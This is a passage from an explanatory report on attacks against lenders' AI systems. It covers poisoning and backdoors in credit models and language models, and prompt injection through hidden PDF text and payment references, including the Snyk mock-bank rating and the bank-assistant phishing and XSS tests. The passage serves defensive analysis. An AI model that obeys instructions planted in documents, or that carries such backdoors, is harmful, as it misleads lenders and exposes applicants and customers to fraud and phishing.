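Here $40/0.18 - 200 = 22.2$, so 23 would do. Someone who can edit existing rows needs fewer still.

| What the attacker does | Records touched | Couriers' default rate afterwards |
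|---|---|---|
| Add repaid loans | 23 | 40 of 223, or 17.9% |
| Relabel defaults as repaid | 5 | 35 of 200, or 17.5% |
| Give defaulters a different occupation | 5 | 35 of 195, or 17.9% |

In a table of 50,000 loans, 23 records are less than 0.05% of the rows. Researchers usually state a poisoning rate as a share of the whole table, but an attacker targeting one small group only has to outweigh the data on that group.

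A real credit model weighs many inputs at once, so its estimate for couriers won't equal their simple average. Researchers therefore state poisoning as two problems, one inside the other. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, write it as

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(D,\hat\beta)\quad\text{where}\quad \hat\beta=\arg\min_{\beta}\Big[L(D\cup D_p,\,\beta)+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2\Big]$$

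Here $D$ is the table of genuine loans, $D_p$ is the set of attacker's records, $L$ is the log loss summed over all loans, and $\beta$ is the vector of model weights. The $\lambda$ term discourages large weights. The lender solves the inner problem on the right by training on the genuine and the attacker's records together, which gives the weights $\hat\beta$. The attacker solves the outer problem by choosing records that make $\hat\beta$ perform as badly as possible on the genuine loans.

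The outer problem is hard because testing each candidate set of records requires retraining the model. Costa and colleagues avoided this. Because the penalised loss has exactly one minimum, they could replace the training step with the condition that the slope of the loss is zero there, and solve for the records and the weights together.

An attacker in lending would usually have a narrower goal than making the model bad at everything. If the attacker wants couriers approved, $L(D,\hat\beta)$ in the outer problem is replaced with the number of couriers below the cutoff, and if the attacker wants to harm women, with the gap in approvals between the sexes. The inner problem stays the same because the lender still trains the model in the same way.

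### Changing recorded outcomes

In their survey, Zeng and colleagues illustrate this kind of attack with an experiment from *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (Kure, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025). Kure's team trained a random forest on a dataset of one million insurance claims. Flipping 5% of the labels cut the share of frauds that the model caught from 88% to 47%.

The paper's other figures cannot all be true, however. It gives the poisoned model an accuracy of 74.5%, a false alarm rate of 2.8% and a precision of 0.38, meaning 38% of the claims it flagged were fraudulent. If the model caught 47% of frauds with 2.8% false alarms, about 45% of the test claims would have to be fraudulent to produce that accuracy, but only about 3.5% to produce that precision.

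Kure and colleagues also describe the attack in two ways. In one place they flip 5% of both fraud and non-fraud labels, and in another they flip 5% of the fraud labels only. In a dataset of a million records with a 3.5% fraud rate, flipping 5% of all labels would mark about 48,000 honest claims as fraud, more than the roughly 33,000 real frauds that kept their label, and a model could well fail on such data. Flipping 5% of only the fraud labels would change about 1,750 records, which seems too few to halve detection. The 47% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much damage a 5% attack does. The class imbalance is still a useful warning for lenders, because defaults are also rare, and a small error rate among repaid loans can produce more false defaults than real ones.

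Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, got a very different result for random forests. They randomly flipped labels in two sets of small images, one of digits and one of clothing, each with ten classes. With 20% of labels wrong, the random forest lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, while logistic regression lost 7 points on the digits and 5 on the clothing. Random errors among evenly sized classes partly cancel out, which favours the defender.

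An attacker who chooses the labels with care has a better chance. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, asked how many labels someone would have to change to reverse a single decision, such as the refusal of their own loan. Their attacker knows that the lender uses a linear model, such as logistic regression, but not how the lender trains it. Finding the exact number is computationally intractable for large tables, so they calculated limits on either side of it:

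- For the lower limit, they split the table into small parts, solved each part exactly and added up the answers.
- For the upper limit, they added many copies of the target applicant with the desired outcome, trained a model, and counted the genuine records it then got wrong. Relabelling those records is enough to make the table agree with the model.

On a public dataset with 11,200 training loans, the limits averaged 111 labels (1%) and 3,548 labels (32%). Relabelling the larger set and retraining the model gave the target the desired outcome 93% of the time.

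Those numbers probably overstate the work involved. Gupta and colleagues require some linear model to fit every label in the altered table, so their counts include loans that such a model would misclassify even without an attack. They also tested an older tool, IP-Relabel, which uses knowledge of how the victim trains its model. On the same loans, it found a set of label changes for 60% of applicants and needed only 42 changes on average, but those changes produced the desired outcome just 46% of the time. An insider who knows the training process could therefore have a fair chance of reversing one decision by altering 0.4% of the labels.

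### Adding and altering records

When Costa and colleagues let the attacker add records, the damage varied widely between datasets. They assigned half of the new records to each class in advance and let the attacker choose only the inputs. Adding 5% to the training data cut accuracy by 26 percentage points on spam emails and 13 on banknotes, but by only about 1 on breast cancer biopsies. At 20%, the loss reached 29 points on banknotes and 10 on biopsies. For most of the datasets, finding the records took under a second.

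None of the eight datasets contains loans. The attacker also has two advantages a fraudster would lack. It has access to the whole training table, and it can combine any values within each input's normal range, including combinations no real customer has. A lender's basic checks would catch some of these combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The banknote training set also had only about 400 rows, so 5% was about 20 records. The same share of a large bank's table would be thousands of loans.

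An earlier paper by Jagielski and colleagues, *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), tested poisoning on models that predict an amount rather than a yes or no. Its test data included loan records published by Lending Club, an American online lender. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) extended the tests to many more datasets, one of them also about loans, and found that a model's error generally rose in proportion to the share of poisoned records. So there seems to be no threshold below which this kind of poisoning has no effect.

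In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) attack fairness instead of accuracy. Their ideal result is a model that gives one outcome to every man and the other to every woman. They first train a stand-in model and look for real people whose predictions break that rule. They then add copies of those people's records to the training data, with labels that follow the rule. After each batch, they retrain the stand-in and choose again.

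The table shows what this did to four kinds of model on German Credit. Both columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Growth in the gap between men's and women's predicted outcomes | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 78 | 23.5 |
| Decision tree | 64 | 21.5 |
| Naive Bayes | 27 | 41 |
| Nearest neighbours | 15 | 18.5 |

These results come from adding as many poisoned records as there were genuine ones, although Chan and Tong describe the injected share as a small fraction. A lender would surely notice that its table had doubled in size and that its model had lost a fifth of its accuracy. An older attack in the same comparison, with the same number of records, widened logistic regression's gap by 37 points and lowered its accuracy by 6.5 points. This attack did less harm, but a busy team could more easily mistake the drop in accuracy for the effect of a bad year.

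The models in this experiment also took sex as an input, which US law forbids in lending decisions. Without it, the attacker would have to use inputs that correlate with sex, such as occupation, and the effect would probably be weaker.

### Backdoors in credit models

All these attacks change how the model treats ordinary applicants, so a lender has some chance of seeing them in its statistics. A backdoor changes nothing until an application contains a pattern that the attacker chose, known as the trigger. If $F$ is the trained model and $T$ adds the trigger to an application $x$, the attacker wants

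$$F(x)=\text{the usual answer}, \qquad F(T(x))=\text{approve}$$

To plant a backdoor, the attacker puts the trigger into some training rows and marks those loans as repaid. Khan and Abusaqer did the equivalent with images, using a small white square in the corner as the trigger. The backdoor worked between 97% and 100% of the time on all three types of model, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 3.3 points. The random forest, which had resisted flipped labels well, was among the easiest to backdoor.

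The trigger in a loan application has to be one or more input values, rather than a square in the corner of an image. In their research on distributed backdoors, Xie and colleagues (2019), who also used Lending Club data, set six inputs at once. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) found in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, known as TabDoor, that one input was often enough. They tested a loan dataset and three others, mainly on transformers (the type of neural network behind language models), and confirmed that the attacks also worked on XGBoost, a popular tree-based method. When the trigger was an impossible value, poisoning 3% of the rows gave almost complete success in all but one case, whichever input they used.

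Because anyone inspecting the data could spot an impossible value, Pleiter and colleagues also tried setting three inputs to their most common values, a combination that appeared in no genuine row. Each value looked normal, and in most cases the backdoor still worked nearly every time at a poisoning rate of 3% or less. The attack also succeeded more than 90% of the time in most experiments when they poisoned only rows that already had the desired label and left the labels unchanged.

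*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) describes a trigger that is harder to spot because it looks different in each poisoned row. The attack turns categories such as occupation into numbers, then calculates one set of small shifts and applies it across all of a record's inputs. In tests on five datasets and four types of model, including XGBoost, it succeeded nearly every time in most cases. It also worked on Google's commercial model-building service.

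In both studies, the attacker could read the entire training table and rewrite rows in it. The attacker must also put the trigger into a later application. An applicant chooses the loan's amount, term and purpose, but the credit bureau supplies the number of missed payments. Someone who only fills in the form therefore can't use a trigger that shifts every input, as the one in *CatBack* does. A lender worried about backdoors should check most closely for unusual patterns in the few fields that applicants control.

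### When banks train a model together

Several banks may want a model that has learned from all their loans, without showing one another their customers. In joint training, also called federated learning, a coordinator sends every bank the current weights $w_t$. Bank $i$ trains on its own loans and returns only its change to the weights, $u_i$. The coordinator averages the changes:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i$$

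Banks have at least tried joint training. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) cites a 2019 case study in which FATE, a toolkit for such training, supported credit risk management for small firms.

The arrangement protects customers' privacy but makes poisoning harder to see, because only the bank itself can inspect the loans behind its update. A dishonest participant can alter its update directly, without using false loans. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) simulates this attack on 2.26 million Lending Club loans, divided by state among 51 imaginary banks. Averaging would shrink the altered update to a 51st of its size, so the attacker first multiplies it by a large factor.

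Xie and colleagues divided the attack among several participants, each of whom trained on a piece of the trigger. The finished model responded to the complete trigger. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reports their conclusion that splitting the trigger makes the attack more effective and helps it get past the coordinator's defences.

That conclusion now looks largely mistaken. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, point out that the original comparison was between several attackers, each using a piece of the trigger, and one attacker using the whole trigger, so it changed both the number of attackers and whether the trigger was split. They reviewed 19 studies and found none that compared the same number of attackers with and without splitting. In their 875 training runs, adding attackers raised the success rate in every setting they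 measured, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by −16.5 to +18.5 points, depending mostly on where the pieces sat in the image.

They tested only images, and a loan table has no spatial layout, so the more detailed results may not carry over. The main result probably does: the attack's success depends on how much poisoned material reaches the coordinator. Banks can limit that amount by contract, with a small number of named members and a cap on each member's weight. The tested models also responded to single pieces of a split trigger, at a median of 86% of the whole trigger's success rate, so a defender who tests only for complete triggers would miss most of what the model had learned.

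Joint training can also combine different facts about the same people, such as a bank's loan records and a phone company's payment data. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a participant that holds only some of the inputs and never sees who defaulted can still plant a backdoor, but the coordinator can repel such attacks more easily.

### Poisoned document readers

Many lenders will buy a language model and fine-tune it on their own payslips and bank statements. Poison can enter at either stage.

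Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, showed that an attacker can poison a language model in the first stage without controlling a fixed percentage of its training text. Researchers had assumed that a fixed percentage was necessary, which made this stage look safe because for a large model it would mean an enormous number of documents. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

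The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, so a lender can't solve the problem by adding more of its own clean payslips.

Adding clean data can make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then mixed the same lists with 100,000 ordinary ones for other users. The model fine-tuned on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

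They explain this with a simple regression. Let $a$ be how strongly the model ties the hidden trait to the task (continuing a list) and $b$ how strongly it ties the trait to the trigger (the name). Every poisoned example has both, so the data settle only the total, and training tends to credit the task:

$$\text{poisoned examples: } a+b=1 \qquad\quad \text{clean examples: } a=0$$

The clean examples have the task without the trait. Together, the two equations force $b=1$, and the name becomes a working trigger.

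The experiments used small models, and the effect appeared with images as well as odd number lists. A simple image classifier trained on 500 mislabelled, marked digits applied the false label to other marked digits 10% of the time. Adding 9,000 clean digits to the training data raised that rate to 60%.

This means that testing purchased data separately can miss a backdoor. Suppose a lender buys labelled payslips from a supplier, fine-tunes a test model on them, finds nothing wrong and adds them to its own collection. The test may have passed only because the contrasting examples were missing, so the lender should test the model it trained on the final mixture. Even then, it has to guess the trigger. Nobody has yet shown a backdoor of this kind that makes a document reader misstate an income, but Souly's and Clarke's results make one plausible. A lender that fine-tunes on a few thousand documents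 can at least have people look through them.

### How an attacker would get in

Most of these experiments start with an attacker who can already write to the training table, but gaining that access is the hard part at a real lender.

Insiders have the most direct access to the training data. An employee who maintains the loan database could relabel five couriers' records in a minute. But someone with that access can often approve a friend's loan directly, which works sooner and more reliably than waiting for the next retraining. Poisoning suits an insider who wants many loans approved without a suspicious signature on any of them, or one who wants to damage the lender.

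**Suppliers** matter most to lenders with little history of their own. A new lender may buy past loans from another firm to train its first model, and it has no payment ledger to check them against. Even a seller with no thought of poisoning has a motive to make the loans look good, because good loans sell for more.

Attackers can also corrupt training data through credit bureaus, which criminals have already fed false records. In February 2013, US prosecutors charged 18 people over a fraud that used more than 7,000 invented identities. The prosecutors alleged that the group sent bureaus false information to make these people look creditworthy, then borrowed heavily and never repaid, causing losses of at least $200 million. The group was after the lenders' money, but every such loan also adds a record in which an excellent credit history ends in default. A model trained on enough of these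 records will give good histories less weight, and so give lower scores to honest borrowers with similar files.

**Borrowers** can poison the training data with entirely true records by taking out loans and repaying them. A £5,000 loan over twelve months at 10% costs about £275 in interest, so fifty fully repaid loans would cost less than £14,000. Getting the loans is harder because the lender refuses couriers, which is why the attacker wants to change the model. The fifty loans would have to come through a product with looser rules, and each would need an identity that passes the lender's checks.

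Undetected fraud also corrupts the training data, even when nobody intends it to. If a borrower gets a loan by overstating their income, perhaps with a forged payslip, the false figure goes into the next training run. If the borrower pays for eight months and then disappears, a lender that labels loans as good or bad after six months will have recorded this one as good.

No well-known prosecution concerns the deliberate poisoning of a lender's model, and the attacks that Zeng and colleagues describe are experiments. The lack of prosecutions may be partly because prosecutors can charge false records as ordinary fraud without investigating what a model learned from them. Still, the evidence for a threat to lenders consists of laboratory results and a few plausible routes of attack, and ordinary fraud that corrupts training data by accident is probably a more common problem.

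### Tracing records and waiting for outcomes

The best defence for a credit model is careful bookkeeping. Each row of data should include a record of where it came from, when, and who has changed it since. The lender can then match every loan in the table to money that left its account and repayments that came back. This check would immediately expose the fifty fabricated couriers, because the lender never paid them any money, and would also catch five relabelled defaults, because the ledger shows no repayments.

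This works only for the lender's own loans. For outside data, the lender can test each source in turn by training the model with and without that source's records and comparing the results. Kure and colleagues report that a 2017 study by Baracaldo and colleagues improved detection by using provenance this way, but they note that complete records of origin aren't always available.

A lender that waits longer before recording a loan's outcome can correctly label borrowers who pay for a while and then stop. If it waits 18 months instead of six, a loan abandoned in month eight enters the table as a default. However, a model trained only on loans at least 18 months old will be slow to reflect a recession. Waiting also doesn't protect against an insider, or against a gang that repays in full.

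### Why outlier checks can remove the wrong loans

A lender might instead search for the records that have most influence on the model. Retraining without each loan in turn would be slow, but for logistic regression a standard approximation gives the change in the weights that record $i$ causes:

$$\Delta\beta_i \approx H^{-1}x_i\,(y_i-p_i)$$

$H$ describes how sharply the total loss curves around the trained weights. The loss curves steeply where many borrowers supply evidence, so one record changes the weights little there. The last factor is the model's error on that record.

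In the courier example, the poisoned model puts every courier's default risk at 16%. A fabricated repaid loan ($y=0$) therefore has an error of −0.16, while a genuine default ($y=1$) has an error of 0.84, about five times as large. If the loans are otherwise alike, ranking the couriers by influence would put the 40 real defaulters first and the fakes last. Checking loans in groups works much better. If removing all the loans that arrived from one broker or in one month raises the couriers' predicted risk from 16% to 20%, the lender knows which batch to investigate.

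The same problem affects robust training, which tries to ignore suspicious records automatically. The best-known method is TRIM, from *Manipulating Machine Learning*. TRIM fits a model to part of the data, keeps the records with the smallest errors, fits the model again to those, and repeats until the selection stops changing. Jagielski and colleagues found that it clearly beat four earlier defences, which did not cope well with the attacks in the paper. In the 2020 study, some types of model still made significantly worse predictions after TRIM had cleaned their data, although an improved version of TRIM did better.

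TRIM was built for models that predict amounts, where a poisoned record tends to lie far from the rest. Real defaults, however, are rare and always look like errors. If a lender used such a method to discard the records of the 50 worst-fitting couriers, it would remove all 40 real defaulters and 10 people who had repaid, and a model trained on the remaining records would predict that couriers never default.

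Specialised backdoor detectors also perform poorly on tabular data. Pleiter and colleagues had the most success with Spectral Signatures, which looks for training records that produce unusual activity inside a neural network, but an attacker who knew about it could usually evade it. *CatBack* evaded it in more than 78% of cases, even in the settings least favourable to the attacker. Fine-Pruning, which removes parts of a network that ordinary data don't use, failed more than 75% of the time, and two other detectors caught nothing. These methods examine a network's internal activity or search for the backdoor's trigger, so many don't transfer directly to the tree-based models that most banks prefer.

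In joint training, capping the size of each participant's update helps more. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, used such a cap and added a little random noise. On handwriting data, this weakened backdoors without hurting the model's overall performance. The cap works because attackers rely mainly on enlarging their updates, and a bank that multiplies its update by 51 has it cut back to the same size as everyone else's. Patient attackers can still stay under the cap for many rounds, and a larger number of attackers can do more harm.

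### Guarantees against a fixed number of records

Some defences provably limit how much poisoned records can change a model's decisions. In a method that Levine and Feizi published in 2020, the lender splits its training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned record falls in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 36 of 50 models approve an application, ten added records could change at most ten votes, so at least 26 models would still approve it, whatever those records contained.

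The guarantee covers only ten records, fewer than the 23 that changed the couriers' results. Splitting the data into more parts could raise that number, but each model would have less to learn from. If 2% of borrowers default, a table of 50,000 loans already gives each of the 50 models only 20 defaults.

Differential privacy is no help against a group of 23 poisoned records. At $\varepsilon=1$, it only guarantees that the group changes the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most $e^{23}$, or nearly ten billion.

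Without changing the model, Gupta and colleagues' method gives the lender a lower limit on how many labels someone would have to alter to reverse a particular decision, at least under their definition. A lender could recheck large loans for which this number is low. But the method returns zero for many applicants, which means only that it could not prove any safety against altered labels.

### Comparing with a frozen model and rolling back

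A patient attacker can poison a model in steps too small to notice. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Zhan and colleagues, who added a few malicious records before each of 15 updates to a model trained on artificial data. The model misclassified 0.21% of cases after five updates, 0.73% after ten and 30% after fifteen. A lender that compared each version only with the one before would have seen almost no change for most of that time.

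A lender can catch gradual drift by keeping an old model frozen and running it alongside the new one. Changes too small to notice from month to month will show up against a model from two years ago. The lender should compare approvals by group as well as in total, since a change for one group, such as couriers, would barely move the average.

A frozen model is also one of the few practical checks for a backdoor. The lender doesn't know the trigger, but the attacker must eventually submit an application that contains it. The new model will approve that application, and the frozen one, which wasn't trained on the poisoned rows, will probably reject it. Staff can review any application that the two models score very differently. The check fails if the frozen model's training data was already poisoned. It also produces false alarms, because a newer model should score some applications differently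 when the economy has changed.

A lender that finds poisoning has to go back to a clean version, which it can do only if it has kept dated copies of both its models and its training tables. Retraining a logistic regression or a tree-based model without the suspect rows takes little computation. A document reader is harder to repair. If the backdoor came with a model from an outside company, the lender can't remove the rows that caused it, and further training on clean text may not help much, because it weakened a backdoor only slowly in Souly and colleagues' tests. The lender would have to change models. A rollback also can't undo the loans that the poisoned model has already approved.

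## Hidden instructions in loan documents

Unlike data poisoning, prompt injection doesn't require access to a document reader's training data. An applicant can try it by uploading a single PDF in the usual way.

### Why a language model can mistake data for instructions

A document reader receives the lender's request and the applicant's document as one stream of input. The language model splits this stream into tokens (words or parts of words) and writes its answer a token at a time. If $I$ is the lender's request, $D$ the document and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ the tokens of the answer, then

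$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid I,D)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid I,D,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Any token in the lender's instructions $I$ or the loan documents $D$ can affect any token of the answer, and nothing in the calculation prevents the model from following commands in $D$. Developers put special markers around the two parts and train models to give priority to $I$, but this training doesn't guarantee that they will. Database software can avoid the problem by receiving commands and data through separate channels, so that it never runs a customer's name as a command.

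The lender needs the document to affect the model's answer, so developers can't stop hidden instructions by training the model to disregard the document. If the payslip shows £3,500, the model should write 3,500, and an injected sentence influences the answer in the same way. *How a 30-Word PDF Approved Unsafe Products for Shipment* (Mound, 2026) contrasts such models with older optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of letters into text without interpreting them and so can't follow an instruction.

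Language models' vulnerability to hidden instructions is closely tied to their ability to follow instructions, which makes them useful. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) found that a few models barely reacted to instructions hidden in research papers, but these models also tended to ignore the researchers' own detailed instructions for laying out a review.

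Hidden text can mislead a model without giving it a command. If the text states a false salary, a model that correctly treats it only as data will still report the wrong figure. Such false claims fall outside a strict definition of prompt injection, but attackers hide them in the same places, and researchers often count the two together.

### How a PDF can hold words that nobody sees

When an applicant uploads a payslip as a PDF, the file contains drawing commands that specify each character and its font, position and colour. An underwriter's PDF viewer follows these commands to display the page. The lender's text extractor reads the same commands without drawing the page. It collects the character codes, uses a table in the file to convert them to letters, and passes the resulting text to the model. Many extractors ignore colour, so white text on a white page reaches the model just as black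 text does.

The PDF standard doesn't require what a page displays to match the text that software extracts from it, as Liu and Ming (2026) explain in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*. Allowing the two to differ has legitimate uses, such as helping people search a document or have it read aloud. Liu and Ming found 25 ways to create a mismatch, which fall into four types.

| Type | What the underwriter sees | What the extractor passes on | Methods |
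|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible text | Nothing | Words in white or tiny type, beyond the page edge, behind an image or on a switched-off layer | 11 |
| Substituted text | The true words | Different words, from the file's own record of what its characters or passages stand for | 3 |
| Reordered text | The true words in a sensible layout | The same words in another order, which can attach a figure to the wrong label | 3 |
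| Misread fonts | The true words | Wrong characters, because the font lacks information and the extractor has to guess | 8 |

A search for invisible words would miss substituted text, because everything in the file is visible. The page could show £3,500 while the extractor returns £5,000.

Liu and Ming tried the 25 methods on 16 PDF tools, and every tool failed on some of them. Ten of the tools can both display a PDF and extract its text. Among these, the displayed and extracted text differed for nine methods in Adobe Acrobat and for 22 in Pdfium, the PDF engine in Google's Chrome browser.

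They then sent such documents to seven commercial AI services. Every service reported planted text as part of the document. The number of methods that worked ranged from 12 on Gemini 3 to 21 on GPT-5.4. They counted a method as working if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, but most of the working methods succeeded at least eight times. In 1,260 control runs with the same visible content and no trick, no service produced the planted text. The experiment shows that hidden text reaches models and that they repeat it. It doesn't test whether they obey hidden commands, because the planted text contained only harmless claims and answers.

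Exposure depended more on the software that prepared the PDF for the model than on the model itself. GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 methods through OpenAI's service but 17 through Microsoft's Azure. Gemini's web chat was exposed to none in documents of up to 80 pages but to 21 at 120 pages. It apparently read the shorter documents as pictures of the pages. A lender that combines an applicant's statements, payslips and tax returns into one long file could cross such a threshold without knowing it.

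### A mock bank's credit rating

The best-known demonstration involving credit is *Prompt Injection Exploits Invisible PDF Text to Pass Credit Score Analysis*, from Snyk, a company that sells software security tools. In it, a customer of a mock bank uploads a financial statement as a PDF. The bank's software extracts all the text and sends it to gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, which rates the customer as excellent, fair or poor. Under the bank's rules, high spending and low income should lead to a poor rating. The software sends these rules in a labelled message, separate from the customer's text, which is a standard precaution.

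The model rated the original statement poor. Snyk then made a copy with an extra passage in white type. The passage was worded as an official update and described a letter in which the bank's manager vouched for the customer. It also contained favourable details about savings and credit, along with instructions to give the top rating and record that the manager had approved it. The two statements looked identical, but the model rated the second one excellent.

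The passage combined false facts with a direct command, so the demonstration can't show which of them changed the rating. The false facts in the letter may have misled the model, as a forged reference would mislead an underwriter, or the command may have let the applicant set the rating.

Snyk showed one successful attack but gave no success rate. It also used a setting that makes the model's replies vary, so the same file might have received a different rating on another attempt. The model was already old at the time, and newer ones are often harder to manipulate this way.

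The mock bank's design is also unusual because it let a language model rate the customer directly, which none of the banks in the European workshops did. An ordinary credit model receives only numbers, so hidden text cannot instruct it. But hidden text can still feed it a false salary, as a forged payslip would, and an underwriter who opens the file will see nothing wrong with the page.

### Instructions in payment references

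Injected text can also reach a lender in an unaltered bank statement, because anyone who sends a payment can usually write a short description that appears in the recipient's transaction history.

Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a controlled test of this route by their security company, Blue41, at a European digital bank. The attacker sent a customer €0.02 with instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant to show recent transactions, it retrieved this payment with the others and displayed a phishing message that looked like the bank's own request to log in again. Customers would have good reason to trust such a message because it appears inside the bank's app and can mention their real transactions.

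The bank's existing filters against prompt injection failed because the testers had made the instructions resemble ordinary payment data. Blue41 later confirmed with the bank that its changes had fixed the problem. Blue41 sells monitoring for AI assistants, and its account gives no success rate.

A second security firm went further in testing the assistant at its own business bank, which could look up customer data and start actions such as adding a payee. The assistant displayed payees' names without removing web code from them, so code in a name could run in the customer's browser. According to Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026), the testers put such a name into an invoice in white text, with instructions for the assistant to repeat it in full. When they uploaded the invoice and asked the assistant to add the payee, the code ran in their logged-in banking session. It only retrieved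 the user's email address, but it could have sent the bank other requests as the customer. Extra login checks were the only remaining barrier to emptying the account.

The testers also delivered the code through two one-cent transfers. European payment references allow only 140 characters and exclude several symbols that web code needs, which would normally protect a website, but the assistant joined the pieces and restored the missing symbols. The evidence for the transfers is weaker than for the invoice because, in the recorded test, the testers repeated some of the instructions in their question to the assistant. The bank fixed the fault two days after the testers reported it.

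Neither test involved a loan, but a lender that uses a language model to read transaction histories takes in the same kind of text. An applicant could ask a friend to send one cent with instructions for the model in the payment description, then download a genuine statement. Every figure in it would be correct, and the file would show no sign of tampering. Getting the history directly from the bank would prove that the payment happened, but the history would still include the friend's description.

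The applicant may also be the victim. A hostile former partner could send the applicant a small payment with a description meant to make a model report a gambling problem or an undisclosed debt. So a lender that finds instructions in a payment description shouldn't assume that the applicant put them there. Discarding all descriptions would remove information that helps the lender distinguish a salary from a gift.

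### What an injection can change

The harm depends on what the lender allows the model to do.

| Effect | Example in lending | What could still prevent a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Changed summary | The model's note to the underwriter omits a missed payment | The underwriter reads the original |
| Changed field | The model extracts gross pay of £5,000 instead of £3,500 | The lender compares it with salary payments in the bank statement |
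| Changed decision | The model marks the applicant's income as verified | The lender's rules don't rely on the model's verdict |
| Unauthorised action | An assistant sends a customer's file to a stranger | The assistant has no permission to send files |

Liu and Ming measured the first two effects with planted facts. The most relevant figures on explicit instructions come from industrial paperwork. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five language models turn invented source documents into structured records across six tasks. One task, extracting prices and terms from suppliers' quotes, is much like extracting pay from a payslip. The injections succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials.

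In half the trials behind that average, the malicious text was at the end of the user's own prompt, where a loan applicant couldn't put it. When the text was hidden in the source document, the success rate was 57.0%. Three of the five models, all small and freely downloadable, also raised the average because more than 80% of injections worked on them. The rate was 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for a Claude Sonnet model.

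Success also depended heavily on the type of injection. Attempts to change a fact, the type most like inflating a salary, succeeded in every trial with GPT-4o and in 45% of trials with Claude. Orders to abandon the original task never worked on Claude. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers' software counted a success whenever the planted words appeared in the output. In one case, Claude warned that a confidential reference number looked out of place in a quote, but repeated the number in its warning.

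For *CrackedPDFs*, a larger benchmark, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) hid instructions in 9,774 one-page PDFs, including invoices and forms, using white or tiny text, off-page placement and similar methods. They checked that software could extract the hidden text and that it didn't show on the page. They then tested how well detectors found these files, but didn't give the files to a language model to act on, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the attacks succeed.

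In a security test at a global retailer, text in a PDF changed a language model's decision. The model read laboratory reports and recorded whether products had passed their safety tests. Mound describes a PDF that contained no report, just 30 words of plain, visible text stating that the test had been passed and that the order and product numbers were valid. The model marked all three as true. Only the laboratory's name failed a check, and the "passed" result stood anyway. Several earlier versions of the text had failed or only partly worked.

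Mound blames the design, which asked the model to both extract facts and judge them. A lender would make the same mistake if it asked a model whether an applicant's income was verified, instead of having the model extract the employer, date and amount for the lender to check. A false amount could still get through, but the lender would have something to compare it with.

In tests, attacks also changed models' decisions on other kinds of application. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) tested nine language models that screened résumés, and some types of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. But success rates can vary widely even for one model. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), hidden text raised GPT-4o-mini's scores for 96% of the weaker papers from one conference but only 26% of those from another. A lender therefore can't estimate its own risk from these figures and would have to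 test its own documents and software.

### Images that make a model give a chosen answer

White text has no effect on a document reader that works only from a picture of the page. An attacker could instead change the brightness of the picture's pixels so that the model misreads it. This can change an extracted field, as prompt injection can, but it is a different kind of attack because the image contains no instruction.

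Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfeit Answers*, wrote the attacker's task as

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\,q,\,y^{*})\quad\text{where}\quad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i$$

Here $x$ is the page, $q$ is the question the lender's software sends the model about it, and $y^{*}$ is the answer the attacker wants. The loss $L$ is small when the model is likely to give that answer. The attacker repeatedly adjusts $\delta$, the changes to the page's pixels, to reduce the loss, but never changes a pixel by more than $\varepsilon$, so the alterations are hard to notice.

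Researchers tested 1,000 invoice pages on two small models, Pix2Struct and Donut. With changes spread across the page, they could force a chosen answer to one question nearly 100% of the time on Pix2Struct and just under 80% on Donut. When they confined the changes to a small square in one corner, where a stamp or logo might go, the rate was almost 100% on Pix2Struct and below 20% on Donut. Forcing two answers at once, as an attacker would need to do to change both the pay and the date, almost never worked on Donut.

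The target answers were stock phrases such as "No Answer" rather than sums of money, though the researchers expect the method to work for sums too. They also assumed that the attacker knew the exact question and had complete knowledge of the model. Both models were poor at reading these invoices even before the attack.

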